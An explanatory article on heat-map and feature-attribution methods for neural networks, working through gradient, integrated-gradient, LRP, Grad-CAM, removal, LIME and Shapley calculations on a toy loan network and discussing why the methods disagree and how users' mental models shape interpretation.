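# Heat-map and feature-relevance explanations of neural networks: what they show and how they leave out the user's mental model

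## What is a heat-map explanation, and what is a user's mental model?

A heat-map explanation is a picture that marks the parts of an input that counted most towards a neural network's output. These parts may be pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, columns in a row of a table or moments in a recording. Heat maps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. They are post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after training, for a network that was not designed to explain its outputs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts feature attributions, the scores behind a heat map, among the most common post hoc explanations.

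In this field, a mental model is what a user believes about how a system works and what it will do. Users have some of these beliefs before they see a heat map, and seeing one may or may not change them.

### From photograph to heat map

A neural network is a function. An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values, returns a score for every class it covers, such as "pomeranian" or "tennis ball", and picks the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, which determine the scores, until the scores fit the labels on a collection of examples. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. That classifier's internal numbers contain no rule in words for telling a pomeranian from a tennis ball.

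Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They covered one patch of a picture of a pomeranian with a ball using a grey square, ran the picture through the network and recorded the probability for "pomeranian". They repeated this with the square in different positions across the whole picture, then plotted each probability at the square's position to make a map. The network's top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

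*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) set out the standard task behind such a map, which is to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. The map therefore depends on the class as well as the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which introduced one of the most widely used methods, illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covers the cat, and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Both maps come from the same photograph and the same network, so a reader needs to know the class to interpret a heat map.

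### Numbers, pictures and scope

A feature-relevance method computes a list of numbers. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes the input as x = [x₁, …, x_d], where each xᵢ is a feature, such as a pixel or a word, and the network's output as f(x). The attribution of feature i is a score φᵢ(x), which is supposed to measure how much that feature influenced that output. There are many ways to compute φ, and they can give different scores.

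Once the relevance values have been computed, whoever draws the heat map has to choose how to display them. Simonyan and colleagues kept the size of each value and dropped its sign, so their maps do not distinguish a pixel that raises the score from one that lowers it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows attributions both as absolute values and with separate colours for positive and negative. In a single figure of the Grad-CAM paper, evidence for the class is red in some panels and blue in others. A heat map can also look more detailed than the data behind it. For one common network, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, or 196 numbers, which software then stretches smoothly over the photograph.

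Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, drew saliency maps as a plain mask, as contour lines and as a continuous heat map, and asked people whether the map fitted the object in the photograph. The drawing style significantly affected their answers, so people may find a heat map convincing partly because of its colour scheme.

A heat map concerns one output for one input. Simonyan and colleagues also made a second kind of picture, an artificial image whose pixels they adjusted until the score for a class was high. That image depicts the class in general, not any particular photograph. The pomeranian map supports the claim that hiding the face in this photograph lowers the score. It is weak evidence that the network recognises pomeranians by their faces, because that claim covers every other photograph too. Researchers call an explanation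 of a single output local and an explanation of general behaviour global. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists the questions that prompt users to want an explanation, including "What did it just do?", "How does it work?" and "What will it do next?" A heat map addresses the first of these, and users with one of the other questions have to extrapolate.

A heat map also does not identify the training examples behind an output, since many different training sets could lead to the same bright patch over the pomeranian's face. Finding those examples takes a different calculation, which Zhang and colleagues call data attribution. In its simplest version, a researcher removes one photograph from the training set, trains the network again and compares the two outputs for the pomeranian. Repeating this for each photograph produces a ranking of the training photographs,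 which could reveal, for instance, that a batch of mislabelled dogs caused an error.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a further calculation, which scores the network's internal components. Zeiler and Fergus give an example of why this is separate. In their photograph of a car, the strongest response in one late layer of the network was to the lettering on the car, but covering the wheel harmed the classification most.

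### The user's mental model

The notion of a mental model comes from cognitive psychology. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe it as a person's internal representation of a system, built through use and shaped by prior knowledge and expectations. In their example, a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files for version-control software to skip) may unintentionally send confidential data to an outside company. Even an excellent programmer could make this mistake, because it comes from a false belief about the agent.

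Researchers use the term "mental model" loosely, as Sanchez and colleagues complain, and measure it with interviews, drawings, thinking aloud and prediction tests, which do not all capture the same thing. Some researchers study how the user thinks the system works. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) reports a distinction between functional mental models, which concern how one can use a system, and structural ones, which concern how it works. Others focus on the system's competence. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the mental model as the user's understanding of a system's strengths and weaknesses and of where its errors begin and end. For heat maps, it is useful to distinguish the user's beliefs about what the system relies on, what it can do, and what it will output in a given case.

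Users' beliefs about a system's output are the easiest to define exactly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) treats a mental model as a function h. For any new input x′, h(x′) is the output the person expects from the system, or ⊥ if the person cannot tell. The network is also a function from inputs to outputs, so one can count how often the two agree. However, h leaves out the person's reasons, which can differ even between people who expect the same output.

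A user's mental model of a network is separate from their knowledge of the task. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish the function that gives the true answer, the function that gives the network's answer, and the record of where the two differ. A person has an approximation of each. An experienced radiologist may be very good at telling which scans contain tumours but have almost no idea how a particular network will classify them. Chen and colleagues count all three approximations as mental models. Hoffman and colleagues use the term only for the user's understanding of the AI system, which is more convenient here because it keeps mental models distinct from expertise in the task. (They also warn against confusing a mental model with a "user model", which is a computer's representation of the user.) Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati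 (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, similarly distinguish a person's own goals and capabilities from the person's model of the goals and capabilities of a robot or other agent.

An example from birdwatching shows the difference between a heat map and a user's mental model. In *Help Me Help the AI*, a 2022 study of how explanations could support people who use AI, one participant looked at a mocked-up heat map for a photograph of a marsh wren that the AI had misidentified. The map did not highlight the areas that distinguish wren species, such as the white eyebrow that a marsh wren has and a house wren lacks. Drawing on knowledge of wrens, the participant took this to explain the mistake.

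Suppose two birdwatchers who both know about the eyebrow see this map. Ann believes the app works like a field guide, by checking distinctive marks. She concludes that it missed the eyebrow this time, perhaps because of the angle, and that a better photograph will fix the problem. Ben believes the app goes by overall shape and background. He concludes that it never uses eyebrows and that he should ignore its answers on wrens. They reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs about the app, and the map, which covers only one photograph, is consistent with both.

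*See What I Mean?* (2025) proposes a step-by-step account of how people understand explanations, in which their interpretations diverge at a late stage. In its example, the reader notices the most prominent red region, works out what red stands for, and only then combines it with what they know about the network, the data and the explanation method. Ann and Ben would agree up to that last step.

### Two links

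According to Baer and colleagues, a feature attribution is useful only if it accurately reflects the network and people draw the right conclusions from it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the network's output. Baer and colleagues call it correctness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others, and this claim can be false even when the map looks sensible. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any simplified account of a network will be wrong somewhere.

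Forward simulation is a common test of the second link. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) defines it as a task in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) pairs it with counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. Forward simulation would settle the disagreement between Ann and Ben. If they are shown a new photograph of a marsh wren with the eyebrow in plain view, Ann will predict "marsh wren" and Ben will predict another mistake, and the app's answer will show which of them is right.

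The proviso about the true answer matters because a good birdwatcher who simply names the bird will agree with an accurate network most of the time, and will seem to understand the network even if they don't. Baer and colleagues therefore ran their own forward-simulation study on artificial time series, where participants had no expertise to rely on.

Either link can fail while the other appears to work. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a rigged heat map that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every map misrepresents what drove the output. Good results with users therefore don't prove that a heat map is faithful.

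Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes the opposite failure. Some text classifiers have two stages, a selector that picks out words and a predictor that receives only those words. By the usual standard the selected words are a faithful explanation, because the predictor had no other input. But the selector could in effect make the decision itself and signal it to the predictor by highlighting words near the beginning of the text for one class and near the end for the other. A reader would naturally assume that the predictor relied on the meaning of the words, and would be mistaken. To test whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on the pattern of highlights alone, without the text. For one system on film reviews, it recovered the decision 69 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.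 This does not prove that the predictor used the pattern, but it means that a reader cannot assume the natural interpretation is correct, even when the explanation is faithful by the usual standard.

### Three uses

Readers with different purposes need to draw different conclusions, and the evidence on heat maps also differs by purpose.

Developers use heat maps for debugging. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a highlight helps a developer distinguish errors where the network relied on the wrong part of the input from errors where it relied on the right part but still gave the wrong answer, which need different repairs. Developers can also test a suspicion by changing the data and retraining the network, so a misleading map may waste no more than an afternoon. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that much of the research on explainable machine learning has been aimed at developers, and that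 this makes comprehensibility less important, because people who debug a system are prepared to learn its terms.

A doctor or loan officer who checks a network's advice has a different aim, which is to decide the case at hand correctly. Understanding the network matters only to the extent that it helps them judge whether to accept this particular output. A doctor could learn a good deal from a map about how the network tends to behave, but the map would still fail if the doctor kept accepting the network's wrong diagnoses.

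An institution may also owe a justification to the people its decision affects. Chen and colleagues note that defendants and loan applicants may care most about the network's errors and how to appeal. For a loan, the features are usually columns of a table, and the explanation may be a short list of the columns that counted most. Sreedharan and colleagues consider an applicant who learns that a loan was refused for lack of collateral. They argue that if the applicant then produces collateral, it is fair to expect a different decision. That is a lot to expect of an attribution score, and the applicant, unlike the developer, cannot test the explanation before acting on it.

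## How is a heat map computed?

Whether an applicant can rely on an attribution score depends partly on how it is calculated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. Each method requires a choice about what to compare the input with or how to divide the credit among the input's features.

A network with a single neuron is enough to show this. Suppose a lender's network takes in two numbers about an applicant, the collateral a and the savings b, each as a fraction of the loan, and computes the score

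f(a, b) = max(0, 2a + b − 2).

The neuron doubles the collateral, adds the savings and subtracts 2 (a fixed number called the bias). If the result is negative, it outputs zero. This last step is called a ReLU, and many image classifiers contain large numbers of them. An applicant with full collateral and full savings (a = b = 1) scores 1. An applicant with neither scores 0, as does one with full collateral but no savings (2 − 2 = 0) or full savings but no collateral (1 − 2 is negative). The problem is to determine how much of the first applicant's score comes from the collateral and how much from the savings.

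### The gradient and gradient times input

The gradient is the rate at which the output rises when one feature rises slightly and the others stay the same:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Software computes this rate for every feature in a single backward pass through the network, which takes less computation than any other attribution method. The maps that Simonyan and colleagues drew in 2013 show the size of this rate for each pixel. At a = b = 1 the neuron's sum is positive, so the gradient is (2, 1) and a small increase in collateral raises the score twice as much as the same increase in savings.

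These numbers are rates of change, not shares of the score, which is only 1. They also hold only close to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and accounts for the whole output. Similarly, if a lender's network stopped counting savings above some ceiling, a rich applicant's savings would receive an attribution of zero.

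A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying the gradient by the input is an idea from linear models, where a coefficient times a value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. For the toy network both values are 1, so the result is (2, 1) again. The two numbers add up to 3 because the formula treats the slope at (1, 1) as if it continued down to zero, but the ReLU cuts it off. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which makes the maps less speckled.

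### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's own method avoids the flat-region problem by collecting gradients along a whole path. The user first picks a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of every feature, such as a black image. Software then moves from x′ to the actual input x in a straight line, records the gradient at each step, averages those gradients, and multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

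φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In practice the integral is a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

With a baseline of zero, every point on the line for the toy network has a = b = α, so the neuron's sum is 3α − 2. Over the first two-thirds of the line, this sum is negative, so the output and gradient are both zero. Over the last third, the gradient is (2, 1). The average gradient is therefore (2/3, 1/3), and since each feature changes by 1 along the line, the attributions are also (2/3, 1/3).

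The attributions add up to 1, the change in output between the baseline and the input. Their sum equals this change for any network that is smooth almost everywhere, because the method adds up the small changes in output along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and consider it most useful when the numerical value of the score matters, as in setting an insurance premium.

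Completeness does not determine the individual attributions, though. Suppose the path first raises the collateral from 0 to 1 and only then the savings. The score stays at 0 while the collateral rises and climbs to 1 while the savings rise, so the savings receive the whole attribution, (0, 1). In the opposite order, the result is (1, 0). Both paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that always gives equal attributions to two features that play the same role in the function and have the same values.

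### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron j holds an amount of relevance Rⱼ and distributes it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. If neuron i has the value xᵢ and the connection to j has the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and the basic rule is

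Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

The toy network's output neuron has a relevance of 1. The collateral contributed 2 and the savings 1, so they receive 2/3 and 1/3 of that relevance. Integrated gradients gave the same answer through a different calculation.

However, the neuron also received −2 from its bias, and versions of LRP differ in how they handle it. If the bias counts as a third contributor, the contributions add up to 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. The features then receive 2 and 1, and the bias absorbs −2. Small totals like this one can make the fractions very large, so one common version adds a small constant to the denominator. Another version, the αβ-rule, deals with positive and negative contributions separately. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) writes it, apart from a small stabilising constant, as

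Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the sizes of the positive and negative contributions, the sums include the bias, and α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0 the toy network gives (2/3, 1/3). With α = 2 and β = 1 it gives (4/3, 2/3), and the bias takes −1. Practitioners often use one rule for the upper layers of a network and another for the lower ones, so "LRP" by itself does not specify a calculation.

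Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection to LRP: two networks that give the same output for every input can receive different attributions. If we copy the collateral in the toy network into two hidden neurons and give the copies weights of 3 and −1, their sum is still 2a, so the output doesn't change. But under the rule that counts only positive contributions, the collateral now contributes 3 and the savings 1, and the attributions move from (2/3, 1/3) to (3/4, 1/4). Gradients and integrated gradients stay the same. It is debatable how serious this is. If the aim is to describe the calculation inside this particular network, it may be reasonable for a different calculation to get a different description. But it is hard to see why the hidden copies should matter to the loan applicant, whose outcome depends only on the output.

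### Grad-CAM

Convolutional image classifiers contain layers whose neurons are arranged in grids called feature maps. Each feature map shows where in the picture some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes its heat map from one of these layers, normally the last.

For each feature map Aᵏ, software computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the value at every position and averages it over all Z positions:

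αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

This average is the weight of the feature map for that class. Software then adds the maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ).

Stretched to the size of the photograph, the grid L is the heat map.

Averaging the gradients discards information about individual positions. Suppose a and b in the toy network were two positions in a single feature map. Grad-CAM would show the average gradient, 3/2, at both positions, although the network gives one of them twice the weight. LayerCAM, a later variant, multiplies gradient and value at each position before adding, and would give (2, 1). There are many other variants, and according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), each new method keeps the basic goal but changes the signal that supplies the weights.

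The choice of layer also affects the heat map. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared heat-map methods on a standard image classifier and included LayerCAM at two layers. On a measure of how much a map changes when the photograph changes slightly, LayerCAM scored 2.7 at one layer and 5.5 at the other. Grad-CAM's values don't add up to the class score, so a region's brightness doesn't show what percentage of the score came from that region.

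### Removing parts of the input

Removal methods need no access to the network's interior. Occlusion, the method behind Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, replaces a part p of the input with a filler value and records the drop in the output:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced).

In the toy network, setting either the collateral or the savings to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the attributions are (1, 1). They add up to 2, twice the score, because a high score requires both features and each is credited with all of it. When features can substitute for each other, the attributions add up to less than the score. If the network were f = max(a, b), removing either feature alone would leave the score at 1, so occlusion would give both an attribution of zero.

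Hiding several parts at once can reveal such dependencies. RISE covers the input with many random masks, each of which keeps every feature with probability p, and scores a feature by the average output over the masks that keep it:

φᵢ = (1/Np) · Σₙ f(x under mask mₙ) · mₙᵢ,

where N is the number of masks and mₙᵢ is 1 if mask n keeps feature i and 0 if it hides it. With p = 1/2, a mask that keeps the collateral also keeps the savings half the time, and only then is the score 1. So the collateral gets 1/2, and by the same reasoning so do the savings.

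LIME uses masked inputs too, but fits a simple formula to the results. It generates masked versions of the input, runs them through the network, and looks for the linear formula g(m) = w₀ + Σ wᵢmᵢ that best reproduces the outputs. "Best" means the smallest value of

Σ π(m) · [f(x under mask m) − g(m)]²,

where the weight π(m) is larger for masks that leave the input nearly intact. A further penalty usually keeps the formula short. The coefficients wᵢ are the attributions. For photographs, LIME normally masks superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels that a separate program has grouped together.

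The toy network has four possible masks and outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. If all four masks have equal weight, the best linear formula has coefficients (1/2, 1/2). If a mask's weight halves with each feature it hides, the coefficients become (2/3, 2/3). If the mask that hides both features has zero weight, they become (1, 1), the same as occlusion. So a setting that users may never look at can double the attributions in this example. The formula is also only an approximation, since with equal weights it predicts 3/4 for the full input, where the network gives 1.

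### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players. For attribution, the features are the players and the output is the payoff. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order, and record how much the output changes when each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. With d features in a set N, and v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present, the formula is

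φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S have arrived before feature i.

The toy network's two features, collateral and savings, can be added in only two orders. In either order, the first feature contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each feature's average contribution is 1/2. Occlusion measures only what a feature contributes when it is added last.

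Shapley proved that this is the only division with these four properties: the shares add up to the total; interchangeable players get equal shares; a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing; and if two games are combined, the shares combine in the same way. This proof gives Shapley values much of their appeal. But it takes v as given. A network has to receive some number for every feature, and as Sarpong and Commey stress, the proof does not specify the network's output when a feature is "absent".

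The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since 20 features already give more than a million subsets to evaluate. SHAP is a group of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with a particular set of weights. KernelSHAP also requires the formula to be exact when all features are present and when none are. This requirement forces the two coefficients in the toy network to add up to 1, and the best fit is again (1/2, 1/2). For larger inputs, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the subsets, so its results are estimates.

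### The choice of baseline

So far "absent" has meant zero, but other baselines are possible. Suppose the baseline for integrated gradients is an applicant with full collateral and no savings, (1, 0). Only the savings change along the path, and the score rises from 0 to 1, so the attributions are (0, 1). If we change only the baseline, to an applicant with full savings and no collateral, the attributions become (1, 0).

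Both results are correct as comparisons. The first explains why this applicant scored higher than someone with collateral alone, and the second why the applicant scored higher than someone with savings alone. Readers need to know which comparison the numbers refer to. A refused applicant with neither collateral nor savings gets attributions of (0, 0) from a baseline of zero, because the applicant is identical to the baseline. Compared with the successful applicant at (1, 1), the same person gets (−2/3, −1/3), which is at least about the refusal.

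For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline and recommend checking that the network's score for it is close to zero. But the formula multiplies by the difference between pixel and baseline, so every black pixel gets zero. The heat map therefore cannot highlight a black cat's fur, even if the network depends on it. Another option is the average training image, which is a uniform grey for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs. Attributions can also be computed against many training examples and averaged. This avoids relying on a single arbitrary baseline, but makes the comparison harder to describe.

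Removal methods and SHAP require the same choice, which is harder because features are often related. Filling a gap with a fixed value can produce inputs that never occur, such as a photograph with a grey square in it, and the network's output for them may be erratic. An alternative is to use values that are likely given the other features. If collateral and savings were always equal in the lender's records, the likely filler for a missing savings figure would be 1, and removing the savings would not change the network's output. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues favour fixed or independent fillers because the alternative mixes up association and causation, while Aas and colleagues prefer likely values for risk management because independent fillers test the network on cases that never arise. The better choice seems to depend on whether the user cares about the network's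 calculation or about its behaviour on realistic cases.

### Why the methods disagree

The table collects the results for the toy network at a = b = 1, with zero as the baseline where one is needed.

| Method | Collateral | Savings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | How fast does the score rise if this feature rises slightly? |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | How much would the feature add if that slope held all the way from zero? |
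| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | How much of the rise came from this feature as both grew together from zero? |
| LRP (positive contributions only) | 2/3 | 1/3 | What share of the neuron's positive input came from this feature? |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | How much does the score fall if this feature alone goes to zero? |
| RISE | 1/2 | 1/2 | What is the average score when this feature stays and the other is hidden at random? |
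| LIME (equal weights) | 1/2 | 1/2 | What is this feature's coefficient in the best linear approximation? |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does this feature add on average if features arrive in random order? |

All of these rows are correct. An applicant deciding whether to save a little more or pledge a little more collateral needs the gradient, while one who wants to know whether the loan would still be approved without the collateral needs occlusion. A report that only calls the collateral "twice as important" or "equally important" omits the method used, which readers need to interpret the claim.

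The disagreement comes mostly from the ReLU, which makes each feature's effect depend on the other feature's value. Without it and the bias, the network would be f = 2a + b, and the gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values would all give (2, 1). *GRANITE* (2026) identifies two sources of disagreement, such interactions and the handling of absent features. It also shows that when features are correlated, methods can disagree even about a feature that enters the network purely linearly.

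Sometimes two methods give different answers and there is no obvious practical reason to prefer one. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller value all along the path and therefore determines the output. Shapley values give 1/2 to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from their baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues, who developed integrated gradients, concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

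### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree on real data and what practitioners do about it. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree. The data scientists cared about the top features, their order and their signs. Almost none compared the numerical scores, which they considered to be on different scales.

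Krishna and colleagues then compared the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP. On a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This pattern follows from the formulas, because the first pair measures slopes and the second multiplies slopes by the distance from a baseline.

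On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top features in the same position. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, applied to superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, applied to single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Some of that gap may arise because tens of thousands of pixels are hard to rank when most of them hardly matter.

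Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the risk-score network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7 per cent of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. The second kind of reason is worrying because someone who picks the explanation that fits what they already believe about the network can't learn from it that the belief is wrong. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

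Newer measurements also show partial agreement between methods. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten top features overall but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP, so a list of the three most important factors would include it under LIME and omit it under SHAP. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on images of blood smears. On average, the areas highlighted by two methods overlapped in 58 per cent of their combined extent. In one case the overlap was 29 per cent. Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact, LIME highlighted the body of the parasite, and SHAP highlighted nothing in particular. The study proposes sending such cases to a human for review.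 This is a sensible use of disagreement, although agreement between methods doesn't show that they are right.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between heat-map methods is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share the same baseline, path and notion of absence, and that it otherwise reflects differences in those choices.

### Transformers and language models

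Many of these methods date from when the typical network to be explained was a convolutional image classifier. Today's language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or square patches of an image, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network recomputes the weights for each input.

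The gradient, integrated gradients and the removal methods need no new formula for language models, but users have to redefine the features and the output. A language model produces a score for each possible next token, so a heat map over a prompt explains one token of the answer, and a full answer has one heat map per token. Integrated gradients need a path from baseline to input, but there are no intermediate values between words. The path therefore runs through the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, usually starting from a list of zeros, and most points along it don't correspond to any text.

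*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) used integrated gradients as its main gradient-based method for a transformer that classified text. It also tried a form of KernelSHAP, but practical constraints limited this mostly to qualitative analysis. One obvious constraint is that the number of token subsets doubles with each extra token. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computed attributions for 116 patterns of activity inside a language model instead of for words. The rankings from integrated gradients, a second gradient-based method and SHAP had correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so the methods disagreed about these internal patterns too.

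Attention weights look like a ready-made heat map, since they record how much each token drew on every other. A single layer's weights are not enough, however, because later layers mix tokens that are already mixtures. Attention rollout handles this by multiplying the layers together:

Ã = product over layers ℓ of (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2,

where A⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of attention weights in layer ℓ. The term I, which stands for each token's link to itself, is there because a transformer also carries every token forward unchanged alongside the attention step. If a token gives 0.2 of its attention to another, rollout counts 0.1 for that layer. The method is fast, but it ignores everything the network does apart from attention, and the result is the same whichever class the user wants explained. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that quite different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions.

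LRP needed the most changes to work on transformers. Its central principle is that the relevance entering a layer equals the relevance leaving it, and two transformer components break this. One is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a token's numbers and divides by their spread. Doubling all the input numbers leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times input, computed through this step, sums to zero for each token, whatever the output. The other is attention, where the input affects both the information being averaged and the weights used to average it.

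One solution, called conservative propagation, treats the attention weights and the normalising factors as fixed at the values they had for this input. The remaining calculation is linear, so the basic rule works again. *Playing the Network Backward* takes this approach in a 2026 method for image transformers, as does DAVE, another recent method. The resulting explanation covers what information flowed through the network given where attention went, but not why it went there. A developer may need to know why if a language model has picked out the wrong sentence in a document. AttnLRP, a 2024 method, also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, so it covers more of the network.

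According to *Playing the Network Backward*, researchers have recently used such attributions to find which attention components retrieve facts from the prompt and which supply facts learned in training, to steer a model's output towards its instructions, and to locate the circuits inside a model that perform a task. In these uses, a program may act on the scores without anyone looking at a heat map.

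### Tracing an output to training data

The simplest way to trace an output to training data is leave-one-out retraining, the remove-and-retrain procedure described earlier for the pomeranian. Doing this for the classifier that Zeiler and Fergus studied would take 1.3 million training runs.

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them from statistics. Training chooses the network's internal numbers θ to make the average loss as small as possible, where the loss L(z, θ) measures the error on example z. Suppose example z counted very slightly more or less than the others. The best θ would shift a little, and calculus gives the direction and size of the shift. Removing z from a set of n examples amounts to reducing its weight by 1/n, so the loss on a test example changes by approximately

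(1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The two gradients describe how the loss on each example changes with θ. If they point in similar directions, training on z also helped with the test example, and removing z would raise the test loss. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the average loss rises when θ moves in any direction. The steeper the rise in a direction, the more the rest of the training data limits how far θ would move that way if z were removed.

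The simplest model consists of one number, the average of 100 measurements. Suppose the average is 5 and one measurement is 104. Influence functions predict that removing this measurement changes the average by (5 − 104)/100 = −0.99. The true change is −1, since the other 99 measurements average 4.

Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actually retraining a simple classifier on images of handwritten digits. They also found a training image of a 7 that made the classifier less confident about another 7 because, to the classifier, the two images were very different. A search for similar images would not have revealed this effect.

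The approximation is less reliable for large neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that for neural networks the estimates match leave-one-out retraining less well than they match a different quantity, roughly the effect of adjusting the trained network to forget one example while otherwise staying close to its present state. Leave-one-out retraining also has weaknesses. If a fact appears in fifty documents, removing any one of them may change nothing, and random variation between training runs can hide small effects.

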